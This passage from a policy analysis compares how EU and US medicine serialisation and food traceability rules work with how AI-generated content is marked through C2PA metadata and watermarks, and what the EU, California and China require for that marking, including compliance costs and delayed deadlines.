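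Every sale is on record, but the records are in 101 places. The wholesaler's books would show one purchase and 101 sales, or contain a false purchase to hide the difference, but an outsider would normally look at them only during an investigation. The manufacturer might notice if several pharmacies asked about the same number. If each pharmacy had a one in 100 chance of asking, the manufacturer would receive two or more queries only about a quarter of the time. The copies would be much easier to catch if the wholesaler sent several to one pharmacy, because the pharmacy's software could detect the repeated number.

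Once someone becomes suspicious, however, the US records are very useful, because all 101 sets of documents name the same seller and investigators can trace that seller's other sales.

The EU's method depends on each pack having one last legitimate scan, after which any further appearance of its number is suspicious. For prescription medicines, that scan happens when a pharmacist hands over the pack. A photograph that people share has no last legitimate viewing, so decommissioning its mark would mean rejecting every legitimate copy too.

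### Checking the ends or recording every sale

The two systems respond differently to other problems too.

| Problem | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Fails when the pharmacist scans it | Fails if someone asks the manufacturer |
| Real number on many fakes | One pack can pass | Every pack may pass |
| Stolen pack | A scan reveals the theft if someone has reported it to the repository | The number still matches, but the seller needs false documents |
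| Genuine box with different contents | The number passes, but the seal may be broken | The number passes |
| Recalled lot | A scan shows the recall, but the system does not show where unsold packs are | Sales records lead to the pharmacies that bought the lot |

The EU system is better for checking whether a pack should be dispensed, while the US system is better for finding out which firms have owned it. This is mostly because they collect data at different points. An EU repository may receive no information about a pack between the manufacturer's upload and the pharmacist's scan, and US records stop just before the pack reaches the patient.

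The EU repository logs every scan, which helps investigators, but it doesn't list sales. The European Commission found that the log was not immediately available in cross-border investigations, although the rules say it should be. Manufacturers have asked the EU to make the system track packs through the supply chain, and some national authorities support the idea because it might help them manage shortages.

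A country could combine the two systems by recording every sale and decommissioning the number at the end. It would then have to pay for both, and pharmacies would have two sets of data that could contain errors. The American system is weak against copied numbers because it lacks a routine check at the counter and a shared record of which numbers pharmacists have already used. The same bar code would work in either system.

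### Whether there are fewer fakes

Neither system has a good before-and-after measurement of falsified medicines in the legal supply chain. The EU has made the more serious attempt. Its directive required the European Commission to report on trends within five years of the detailed rules taking effect, but the Commission concluded in its 2024 report that it could not yet make a firm assessment.

According to the report, the European Medicines Agency knew of 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016, or five a year, and 11 confirmed cases from 2019 to the time of the report, or about two a year. These counts are not directly comparable, because a potential case is not the same as a confirmed one. The agency also did not keep separate records of falsified medicines in the earlier period, and its later records cover only medicines that the EU authorizes centrally. National authorities handle the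 rest, and they do not all classify cases in the same way.

Scanning also affects the count, because pharmacists who check every pack will find fakes they would once have dispensed. The number of detected cases could therefore rise while the number of fakes falls. Counting alerts instead would not solve this, since most come from wrongly uploaded data, scanner problems and packs scanned twice.

The Commission nevertheless reports "substantial and steady progress in detecting falsified medicines", which is hard to reconcile with its own view that the data show no clear trend. Its claim that the system makes it harder to get fakes into the legal supply chain is more convincing, because it follows from how decommissioning works. Melia and colleagues also describe a real example from Germany in 2023, when a scan exposed falsified Ozempic, a diabetes drug, because the serial numbers on the packs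 were inactive. This shows that the check can catch a fake, but it doesn't show how many fakes pharmacists missed.

There may have been few fakes to remove. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought their legal supply chains were already safe before the EU rules. Officials may be biased in favor of the chains they supervise, but wholesalers and pharmacists thought the same. Most of the falsified medicines that authorities find are in the illegal supply chain, often on unauthorized websites, where no pharmacist scans the pack.

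The EU also has no single starting date for a comparison. Belgium, Greece and Italy already had their own systems for identifying individual packs when the EU adopted the directive. Greece joined the EU system only in 2025 and Italy in 2026, according to Queirós. In the other countries, pharmacies connected and began scanning gradually, so not every pack was checked when the rules began to apply in 2019.

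Academic research has not filled the gap. Melia and colleagues searched for studies of how such laws affect manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and patients, and found 13. Eleven concerned the EU directive, and many dealt with the cost and extra work in hospital pharmacies. The review concluded that the laws do not yet clearly achieve their main aim of strengthening the supply chain. This is weak evidence of failure, because the review looked at the effects on legitimate firms and patients and did not measure how many fakes were in circulation. It also cites estimates that 10.5% to 25% of the world's medicines are substandard or falsified. That range can't serve as a baseline for Europe or the United States, because it includes badly made medicines as well as fraudulent ones, and the review notes far fewer examples in richer countries.

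There is even less evidence for the United States. The studies in the review that mentioned the US Act were also about the EU directive. Pack-level tracing is also too recent for a useful comparison. *What does FDA's Small Dispenser Exemption really mean?* (Bolin, 2024), an article for the association of American pharmacy boards, reported that large pharmacies were receiving less than half of the serial-number data files they expected. The exemptions for larger firms ended on various dates in 2025, and the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives small pharmacies until November 27, 2027.

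The most direct way to measure a new law's effect on the rate of fakes would be to buy packs from pharmacies at random and test them in a laboratory. That would be expensive where fakes are rare. If one pack in 100,000 were fake, researchers would have to test about 300,000 packs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and far more to tell whether the law had halved the rate.

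## How AI output is marked, and what the law requires

The EU's rules generally call for two marks on a generated picture, signed metadata and a watermark, while a medicine pack needs only one bar code. Metadata has room for a detailed record but is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove, but it holds very little information, often just enough to indicate which company's system made the picture.

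### Signed metadata

Signed metadata relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a number that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the linked public key.

When ChatGPT generates the picture of the flooded street, OpenAI's software marks the file under the C2PA standard roughly as follows:

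1. It computes a hash of the picture. It skips the part of the file that will hold the metadata, because adding the metadata would otherwise change the hash.
2. It writes some statements about the picture, such as the name of the tool and the fact that AI generated the picture.
3. It signs the hash and the statements together with the private key.
4. It packs the hash, the statements and the signature into a record called a manifest and attaches this to the file. The manifest also includes a certificate, in which an outside issuer confirms that the public key belongs to OpenAI.

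To check the picture, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has painted out a car, the hashes will differ. A forger could put the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would then fail, and only the holder of the private key can make a new signature. The software also checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on its trust list.

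Honest editing also changes the hash, so an editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest. Suppose a newspaper crops the picture. The program checks OpenAI's manifest, computes a hash of the cropped picture, records the crop, links to OpenAI's manifest and signs the new manifest with a different key. Both manifests stay in the file, so a reader can see that OpenAI's system generated the picture and the newspaper's program then cropped it. A food repacker has to keep a similar link between old and new lots, but that link is in the repacker's own records, whereas the manifests are in the picture file.

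After the picture is cropped, a reader's software can still confirm that OpenAI signed the first manifest. But it cannot compare that manifest's hash with the original picture, because the file contains only the cropped version, so the reader has to trust the editing program's comparison.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these statements, and that neither the statements nor the picture has changed since. The statements may still be false, since a dishonest firm could validly sign a claim that a generated picture is a photograph. Even the signer's name is only as reliable as the issuer's checks and the signer's care with the private key. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), the EU's guide to complying with its marking rule, allows an exception to its key-security requirements for some software that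 runs on a user's own computer, where the company may have no secure way to store a key.

### Watermarks

Software watermarks a picture by making tiny changes to many pixels, in a pattern that a matching detector can read as a series of bits (ones and zeros). Because each bit is spread over many pixels, it can survive some damage to the picture. A company can add the watermark to a finished picture or build it into the generation process. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model suppliers to build it in, because this makes compliance easier for other companies whose products use those models.

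A detector will sometimes find a watermark where there is none. Suppose a company uses the same 48-bit pattern in all its pictures. The detector reads 48 bits from any picture and compares them with the pattern. The detector requires only 41 matches, since compression or resizing may garble a few bits.

In an unmarked picture the bits are effectively random, so each has a one in two chance of matching. There are 2^48 possible readings, or about 281 trillion. The number of readings in which exactly *k* bits match is C(48,*k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from 48. The chance that an unmarked picture passes is therefore the sum of C(48,*k*)/2^48 for *k* from 41 to 48:

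87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

This is about 3 in 10 million. The company could detect the mark in more damaged pictures by requiring fewer matches, but it would then mistake more unmarked pictures for marked ones.

| Matches required | Chance that an unmarked picture passes | Marked pictures detected if 10% of bits are misread | Marked pictures detected if 20% of bits are misread |
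|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 1 in 3.2 million | 90% | 23% |
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 | 99.9% | 85% |

These figures assume that each bit is right or wrong independently of the others. That may not be true of real pictures, so a company also has to run its detector on many unmarked pictures and count the errors. Bontcheva and colleagues require such tests on varied content, but set no maximum error rate. Each company uses its own benchmarks until recognized ones exist.

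False matches become more likely if each picture has its own number, as each medicine pack does. Suppose the company has marked a million pictures with different 48-bit numbers, and its detector accepts a picture if at least 41 bits match any of them. An unmarked picture would then match at least one number about 27% of the time. Requiring all 48 bits to match would cut this to about 4 in a billion, but the detector would miss a mark if it misread a single bit. To identify individual pictures reliably, the company would need a longer watermark, which is harder to hide and to read back.

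### Why short text is harder to mark

A picture has so many pixels that a watermark can change them slightly without being visible. Changing a letter in a text produces a spelling mistake, so a text watermark usually depends on word choice.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several reasonable options for the next one. In one common method of marking text, software uses a secret key to divide all the tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", differently at each step. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text will be about 50% green, and marked text might be 60% green.

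A short text can easily reach 60% by chance, just as 25 coin tosses can easily give 15 heads, but 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would suggest a biased coin.

| Length of text | Chance that unmarked text is at least 60% green |
|---|---|
| 25 tokens | About 1 in 5 |
| 200 tokens | About 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 tokens | Less than 1 in a billion |

A detector that required 60% green tokens would also miss about half of the marked texts, because 60% is only their average. The company could favor green tokens more strongly, but the model would then pass over better words more often. Some text is hard to mark at any length because the model has almost no choice of words, as when it quotes a law or names the capital of France.

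Plain text also has nowhere to put metadata. If a user copies an answer from a chat window into an email, only the characters go with it. A PDF, a Word document or a web page can hold metadata alongside its text. Bontcheva and colleagues call text in these formats "containerised text" and treat it like pictures and sound. For free-form text they require only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, although they accept that it may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text. Companies may for now restrict the detector for such text to verified experts.

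### Fingerprints and logs

A company can also recognize its output without marking it, by keeping a record of what it generated. If the record stores fingerprints, it can be used to find altered copies, because similar pictures have similar fingerprints. An ordinary hash would find only exact copies, because any change to the file gives a completely different number.

In one simple method, software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to a grid nine cells wide and eight high. It records whether the left cell is brighter in each pair of neighbouring cells in a row. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the fingerprint has 64 bits. A resized copy might differ in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. To check a picture, the company looks for a stored fingerprint that is nearly the same.

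A log is a direct record of the output. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest logs for text and fingerprints for pictures, video and sound. Neither adds a mark that a deceiver could remove, but the company has to store a record of everything its system generates, and those records may reveal what people used the system for.

The code makes both methods optional and does not accept either as a substitute for marking. Companies that use them may record only the output and must let users control what is stored and for how long. The code also states explicitly that it creates no general duty to keep users' prompts. EU medicine manufacturers, by contrast, must upload every pack's number before the pack goes on sale, but that number reveals nothing about a patient.

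### The EU rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust (able to survive changes to the content) and interoperable (usable across different companies' systems). Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as current technology allows, and regulators must also consider the cost and the type of content.

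According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and since December 2, 2026, to systems that were already on the market.

The requirement for two marks comes from the code, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026, and is not in the Act. Six independent experts drafted the code, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, governments and other groups. They concluded that in most cases no single technique yet meets all four requirements, especially for content that people can share online. Signed metadata is interoperable because it has an open standard, but it is not robust. A watermark is more robust, but standards for reading different companies' watermarks do not yet exist. The code therefore requires both for images, audio,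 video and containerised text. One mark is enough for AI built into certain closed products, mainly ones that give instructions, if the product prevents the output from leaving it.

Signing the code is voluntary and does not automatically make a company compliant with the Act. It does give the company a better idea of what regulators expect, because they will focus on whether it follows the code. Signatories can use a different technique, or only one, if they can show that it performs at least as well. The code formally adds no obligations to the Act, as the Commission says, but a company with only one mark will have to defend that choice to regulators and may find it easier to add the second.

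The Act's marking requirement excludes AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. For example, a photograph needs a mark if AI adds floodwater to it, but not if AI only corrects its brightness. The Act also excludes some uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crimes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define the scope in more detail.

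A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

Providers' marks are meant to be read by software. The Act leaves most visible labels to deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems professionally. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. A less intrusive disclosure is enough for obviously artistic or satirical works. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public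 interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

### California's change of course

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, but the state rewrote much of it less than two months later. According to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the original version applied to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They had to put a hidden disclosure in every generated image, video and audio file, let users add a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting content made by their systems.

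The revised version, SB 1000, took effect on September 30. The text published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organization, removes the user threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. It also removes the visible option. The hidden disclosure must contain the following, to the extent that this is technically feasible:

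- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

The law requires the disclosure to follow widely recognized industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but it does not specify a technique. Signed metadata can hold all five items but is easy to remove, and a 48-bit watermark has room for only six ordinary characters. The law also lets the disclosure link to a permanent website, so a watermark could hold just an identifier and the website could hold the rest. Companies could also argue that nothing better is technically feasible, which makes the requirement much less strict than it sounds.

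The Californian law does not cover text or minor changes to a file, such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the color. SB 1000 exempts video games whose content does not come from users. The original exemption also covered television, streaming, films and interactive experiences, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until 2029, SB 1000 also exempts systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities.

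The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per day, a provider that left its output unmarked for a full year would owe $1.825 million. That is a lot for a start-up but very little for the largest AI companies, which would risk far more in the EU. The penalty for falsely claiming the disability exemption is $50,000 per violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, but private citizens can't.

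The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill before its final amendments, quotes the bill's author, Senator Becker, on why a transparency law would drop its visible labels. He argued that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not either is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found an implied truth effect in their experiment, which supports his argument.

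But visible labels will return through large platforms. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires platforms that had more than two million monthly users during the previous year to detect provenance data and show it to users from January 1, 2027. AB 2713, a companion law to SB 1000, revised these duties. It requires platforms to show whether the data identifies content as coming from an AI system or from a camera (CalMatters, 2026). Most people will probably see only the platform's label, and may still assume that a picture without one is real.

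California's answer is to mark real content too. The Assembly committee describes a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label a significant portion of real content as real, and display both labels prominently. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028 will have to, by default, embed a hidden disclosure in the content they capture. Becker's objection will also apply to the platforms' labels until many photographs have this disclosure.

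A state measure signed on September 30 also bans deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### China and other countries

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year before the EU and Californian rules. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both visible and hidden labels.

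AI services must add a label that people can see or hear to content that could confuse or mislead the public. A mandatory national standard specifies the label's form. On a picture, for example, the height of the letters must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label, in the file's metadata, must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

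The service may provide a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a log for at least six months. This log partly resembles the records food firms keep, because the authorities can later use it to find out who received the unlabelled copy.

Chinese platforms must check the metadata of files that users post for a hidden label marking AI-generated content. If there is one, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user has declared the content AI-generated, as users are required to do, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. These rules set no fines of their own, and regulators punish violations under other laws.

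Other countries have introduced similar duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell people when content comes from generative AI. It allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. India's amended internet rules, in force since February 20, 2026, require visible labels and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata. The United States has no comparable federal law, and in August 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis described federal efforts as still early.

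The main duties in the three largest systems begin on these dates:

| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | AI services, platforms and users in China | Services add visible and hidden labels, platforms check for them, and users declare AI content |
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of new AI systems in the EU | Mark output so that software can detect it |
| August 2, 2026 | Professional users of AI in the EU | Disclose deepfakes and some published text |
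| August 2, 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users in California | Add hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
| September 30, 2026 | All other providers of publicly accessible systems in California | The same |
| December 2, 2026 | Providers of older AI systems in the EU | Mark output so that software can detect it |
| January 1, 2027 | Large platforms in California | Detect, show and preserve provenance data |
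| January 1, 2027 | Sites in California that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California | Include hidden disclosures by default in new devices |

### One hoax under three laws

Suppose someone asks an AI service for a realistic picture of a well-known street under water and a 100-word report of a flood that never happened, then posts both on a social network.

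In the EU, the picture should have signed metadata and a watermark if the service follows the code. The report is only about 130 tokens long, so it can go unmarked. The person who posts them has no duty under the AI Act to label either, because the Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional reasons as a deployer. A newspaper that published them would have to disclose that the picture is a deepfake. It would also have to disclose that the report is AI-generated, unless an editor had reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it.

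California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden disclosure in an AI-generated picture but no disclosure in an AI-generated report. It does not require the person who posts either one to say that AI made it. From January 2027, large platforms will have to tell viewers about the picture's disclosure if it is still in the file and follows a widely adopted standard.

In China, the service would have to put a visible label on both the picture and the report, and a hidden one in the picture's metadata. The person posting them would have to declare that they were AI-generated. Of the three, only China places a duty on the private individual who spreads the hoax, although someone who intends to deceive is unlikely to make an honest declaration.

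## Why firms join, and why deadlines slip

Lot codes, serial numbers and watermarks cost money, and the firm that pays for them often gets only part of the benefit. When a packer keeps good records, much of the gain goes to shoppers who avoid an illness and to other growers whose food can stay on sale. A firm that counts only its own gains may therefore decide against tracing even when the total benefit would exceed the cost.

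### What records are worth to the firm that keeps them

Many firms trace their products voluntarily. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture studied American food companies in *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (Golan, Krissoff and colleagues, 2004). They found that firms traced products mainly to manage stock and deliveries, to find the source of safety or quality problems, and to sell food with qualities that buyers can't see, such as being organically grown. Each firm weighed the costs against its own benefits when deciding how much to record and how precisely to identify products.

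Golan and colleagues were wary of a general mandate, partly because it could make firms collect information that nobody valued. They suggested that if firms recalled unsafe food too slowly, a government could set a standard for recall speed and let firms decide how to meet it.

A firm has less incentive to keep good records when other firms' poor records can still hurt it. During the 2008 *Salmonella* outbreak, shoppers were avoiding tomatoes in general, so perfect records would not have protected a careful grower's sales.

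Records can also expose the firm that keeps them to lawsuits. If nobody can tell whose cucumbers made people ill, the victims have nobody to sue. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models farms that sell to marketing firms, which sell to consumers. Either the farm or the marketer can make the food unsafe. In the model, better tracing makes the responsible firm more likely to pay, so firms have more reason to supply safe food. Poor tracing between consumers and marketers also weakens the incentive for farms, because a claim has to reach the marketer before it can reach the farm.

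The liability that makes tracing useful to the public thus gives firms a reason to stay out. Suppose a cucumber packer's food makes people ill in one year out of 50, and the claims come to $1 million if investigators trace the illness to the packer. With poor records, investigators succeed half the time, so the packer's expected cost is $10,000 a year. With good records, they succeed 90% of the time, and the expected cost rises to $18,000.

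| Effect of joining | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Running the tracing system | −40,000 |
| Better stock control | +15,000 |
| Narrower recalls | +12,000 |
| Extra liability | −8,000 |
| Total for the packer | −21,000 |

The packer will not join voluntarily. But suppose its records would be worth $50,000 a year to shoppers and other growers, by reducing illness and narrowing public warnings. The extra $8,000 the packer would pay in claims is not a loss to society, because it goes to people the cucumbers made ill. Society as a whole would be $37,000 a year better off if the packer joined.

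Now suppose that a supermarket, whose orders bring the packer $60,000 a year in profit, stops buying untraced cucumbers. The packer will join, because losing $21,000 is better than losing $60,000. The packer would ignore the same demand from a corner shop whose orders bring in $2,000. A law can also change the decision, but only if the expected penalty is above $21,000. A fine of $100,000 is too low if inspectors catch one offender in five each year, but high enough if they catch one in four.

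Once the packer has joined, it may also become more careful. Suppose a better washing line costs $7,000 a year and halves the risk of illness. With poor records, the line saves the packer $5,000 a year in expected claims, less than it costs. With good records it saves $9,000, so it is worth buying.

### Buyers who can refuse a delivery

A large retailer can enforce a standard more easily than a regulator. It already handles every delivery, and it can stop ordering from a supplier without going to court. According to LF Decentralized Trust, Walmart announced after the mango trial with IBM that all its suppliers of fresh leafy greens would have to trace their products on the shared system. A supplier that agrees needs data from its own farms, so it has to demand the same of them.

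Many retailers also expected suppliers to follow the FDA's Food Traceability Rule before its deadline, according to Consumer Reports, an American consumer group quoted in Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*. The group worried that postponing the deadline would interfere with this progress. If so, the retailers' demands depended partly on the law. That is plausible, because a supplier has less reason to resist a customer's demand if the law will soon impose it anyway. A law can also settle what the records must contain. Otherwise, a packer that sells to five supermarkets might have to supply five different sets of data.

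Pressure from buyers mostly travels up the supply chain. Walmart can insist on records from a lettuce packer, but the packer can't easily insist that a corner shop keep them. The last firm in the chain sells to shoppers or patients, who rarely ask about lot codes or serial numbers. In the American drug system, that firm is often a small pharmacy, and small pharmacies have had the longest delays.

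### Moving deadlines

The Food Safety Modernization Act became law in January 2011 and gave the FDA until January 2013 to propose record-keeping requirements for high-risk foods. The agency missed that deadline, and the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued. A federal court then ordered the FDA to propose a rule by September 2020 and finish it by November 2022, as Food Safety Magazine recounts. The FDA met both deadlines and gave firms until January 20, 2026, to comply.

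In March 2025 the FDA announced that firms would get another 30 months to comply with its food traceability rule, and in August it formally proposed the extension. Congress then barred the agency from spending that year's funds on enforcing the rule before July 20, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule*. By then, more than 17 years will have passed since the Food Safety Modernization Act, which required the rule, became law.

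Even the 2028 date is in dispute. In August, Beach reported that the Safe Food Coalition, a group of consumer organizations, wanted Congress to undo the delay, citing an ongoing outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that can spread on fresh produce (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). But in October the FDA scheduled a public meeting on draft guidance that would reduce some firms' duties (Beach, 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*). In November, Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, argued that the next few weeks would decide whether anyone would ever have to follow the rule (Marler, 2026, *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*).

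The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 gave firms until November 27, 2023, to trace individual packs electronically. The FDA first allowed them an extra year to get their systems working. *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency then gave small pharmacies until November 2026. In October 2024, the FDA also temporarily exempted larger firms, with deadlines staggered along a medicine's route from the factory to the pharmacy.

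An FDA official announcing the small pharmacies' extension warned them not to treat it as "a justification for delaying efforts". Two years later the agency extended it again, to November 27, 2027. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that the FDA is also surveying pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees on whether they can exchange data on individual packs. The agency plans to publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting before the exemption ends.

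| Who must comply | First date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food firms | January 20, 2026 | July 20, 2028 | 30 months |
| US drug manufacturers | November 27, 2023 | May 27, 2025 | 18 months |
| US drug wholesalers | November 27, 2023 | August 27, 2025 | 21 months |
| Larger US pharmacies | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2025 | 24 months |
| Small US pharmacies | November 27, 2023 | November 27, 2027 | 48 months |
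| AI providers in California | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | 7 months |
| Providers of older AI systems in the EU | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |

### Waiting for the slowest firm

Cost is the most obvious reason for the delays, but it alone does not explain why the FDA postponed the food rule for everyone. FMI, which represents American food retailers and wholesalers, called the rule "so burdensome as to not be achievable" with current technology and resources, and the National Grocers Association worried about small shops. But the FDA can already waive the requirements for a firm in economic hardship if this would not seriously weaken outbreak investigations or otherwise harm the public interest, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Proposal Would Extend Food Traceability Rule's Compliance Deadline to July 2028* (2025).

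The FDA's argument was about coordination. A shop cannot record a lot code that its wholesaler never sent. Suppose cucumbers pass through four firms, and each independently records and passes on the code for 90% of shipments. The code will reach the end of the route for about 66% of shipments (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If three of the firms are perfect and the fourth records and passes on the code for only half its shipments, it will reach the end for 50%.

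The drug supply chain had a similar problem. In a 2021 industry survey cited by RAPS, half of manufacturers and distributors said they were exchanging data in the standard electronic format, but nobody was doing so between distributors and pharmacies. Small pharmacies told the FDA that they needed time and money to develop the technology and also had to set up arrangements with each trading partner.

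The FDA concluded that all the firms covered by the food rule would have to comply "to achieve the full public health benefits". This is true but a weak reason for giving up the partial benefits until 2028. In the example, investigators could trace 66% of shipments, and the five-patient outbreak described earlier shows that even two good records out of three can give them a lead. The FDA could have set an earlier date for packers and a later one for shops, much as it did for drug manufacturers and pharmacies. That would have brought fewer benefits at first, but shops would have received accurate codes while they were building their own systems.

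Firms could want a delay for reasons other than avoiding the work. ReposiTrak sells traceability services and might have been expected to prefer an early deadline, but it welcomed the extension, arguing that firms needed to learn to produce good data before passing it on.

Postponements penalize firms that prepare on time. If the invented packer had joined in January 2026, it would lose $52,500 over the following 30 months, while a competitor that ignored the deadline would lose nothing. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected on similar grounds to earlier attempts in Congress to delay the rule, saying the work of responsible companies would go to waste. A firm that has seen several deadlines move may reasonably wait to see whether the next one does too, and then the FDA will again find that the industry isn't ready.

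The AI deadlines have slipped by months instead of years. The California Legislature moved its start date from January to August 2026, aligning it with the EU's AI Act, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The EU kept August 2 for new systems but gave older ones four more months. Its code of practice came out only 53 days before the August date, so companies had little time to adapt existing products to it.

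AI providers also have an easier task, because they can mark a picture without data from anyone else. They will depend on other companies later, when social networks have to read marks from many providers. California does not require large platforms to do this until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether that deadline will hold.

California changed its requirements as well as its dates. The findings in SB 1000 include the statement that "AI provenance technology is still developing", according to the technology news site TechInformed. The law requires a somewhat different "disclosure verification tool" in place of the detection tool that providers had just built. Morrison Foerster warned companies covered by the old version that they would have to revisit many of their compliance measures. The FDA, by contrast, proposed to move the food rule's date without changing its requirements.

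### Who pays for marking AI output

The provider pays to sign and watermark its output. In California it must also offer a free checking tool, though SB 1000 allows it to use another company's. These costs are probably modest for a large AI company. Losing customers may be a bigger worry, since some people want pictures without a mark and could switch to a service that doesn't add one.

A mark also connects a harmful picture to the company whose system made it, much as a lot code connects an illness to a packer, so Pouliot and Sumner's argument may partly apply. A provider that expects people to trace harmful pictures to it has more reason to keep its system from making them, but also more reason to prefer a mark that is hard to find. The comparison is imperfect because a user asked for the picture and someone else may have spread it, so a court might not hold the provider responsible.

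Most of the benefits go to people who have no contract with the provider, such as a viewer who avoids being fooled or a politician whom a deepfake would have harmed. The provider also benefits, because it can use its own watermark to keep generated pictures out of its next model's training data. Google has an additional interest because other companies use its watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. If regulators come to expect a watermark that works across companies, the owner of the most widely used one will be in a strong position.

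What a social network gains by showing labels is less clear. It might earn more trust from users and advertisers, and it avoids penalties where the law requires labels. But it makes money from attention, and a label could make people less interested in a popular post. The network also gets the complaints if a label is wrong. Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024, before any of the laws described here applied, so it must have seen some advantage. It may have been thinking of its reputation, or of the rules it expected governments to introduce.

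Showing provenance can also cause problems for others. California's 2025 law let platforms display the provenance data themselves, link to another website that displays it, or let users download the content with its data attached. Copyright owners objected that downloads would make piracy easier, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April. To address this objection, the bill would let users download the data without the picture or video.

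### The companies on the EU list

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organizations had signed the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's official list had grown to 266 by November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The list of providers includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Amazon, Apple, xAI and TikTok are not on it. Neither are Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, which is notable because generating pictures or voices is an important part of their business.

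A company that has not signed may still mark its output. Adobe helped found the C2PA, TikTok reads C2PA metadata, and Google counts Apple and ElevenLabs among its watermark partners. They must all obey the AI Act if it covers their products, whether or not they sign. Midjourney's absence may mean it objects to the code, has its own method, or saw no advantage in signing.

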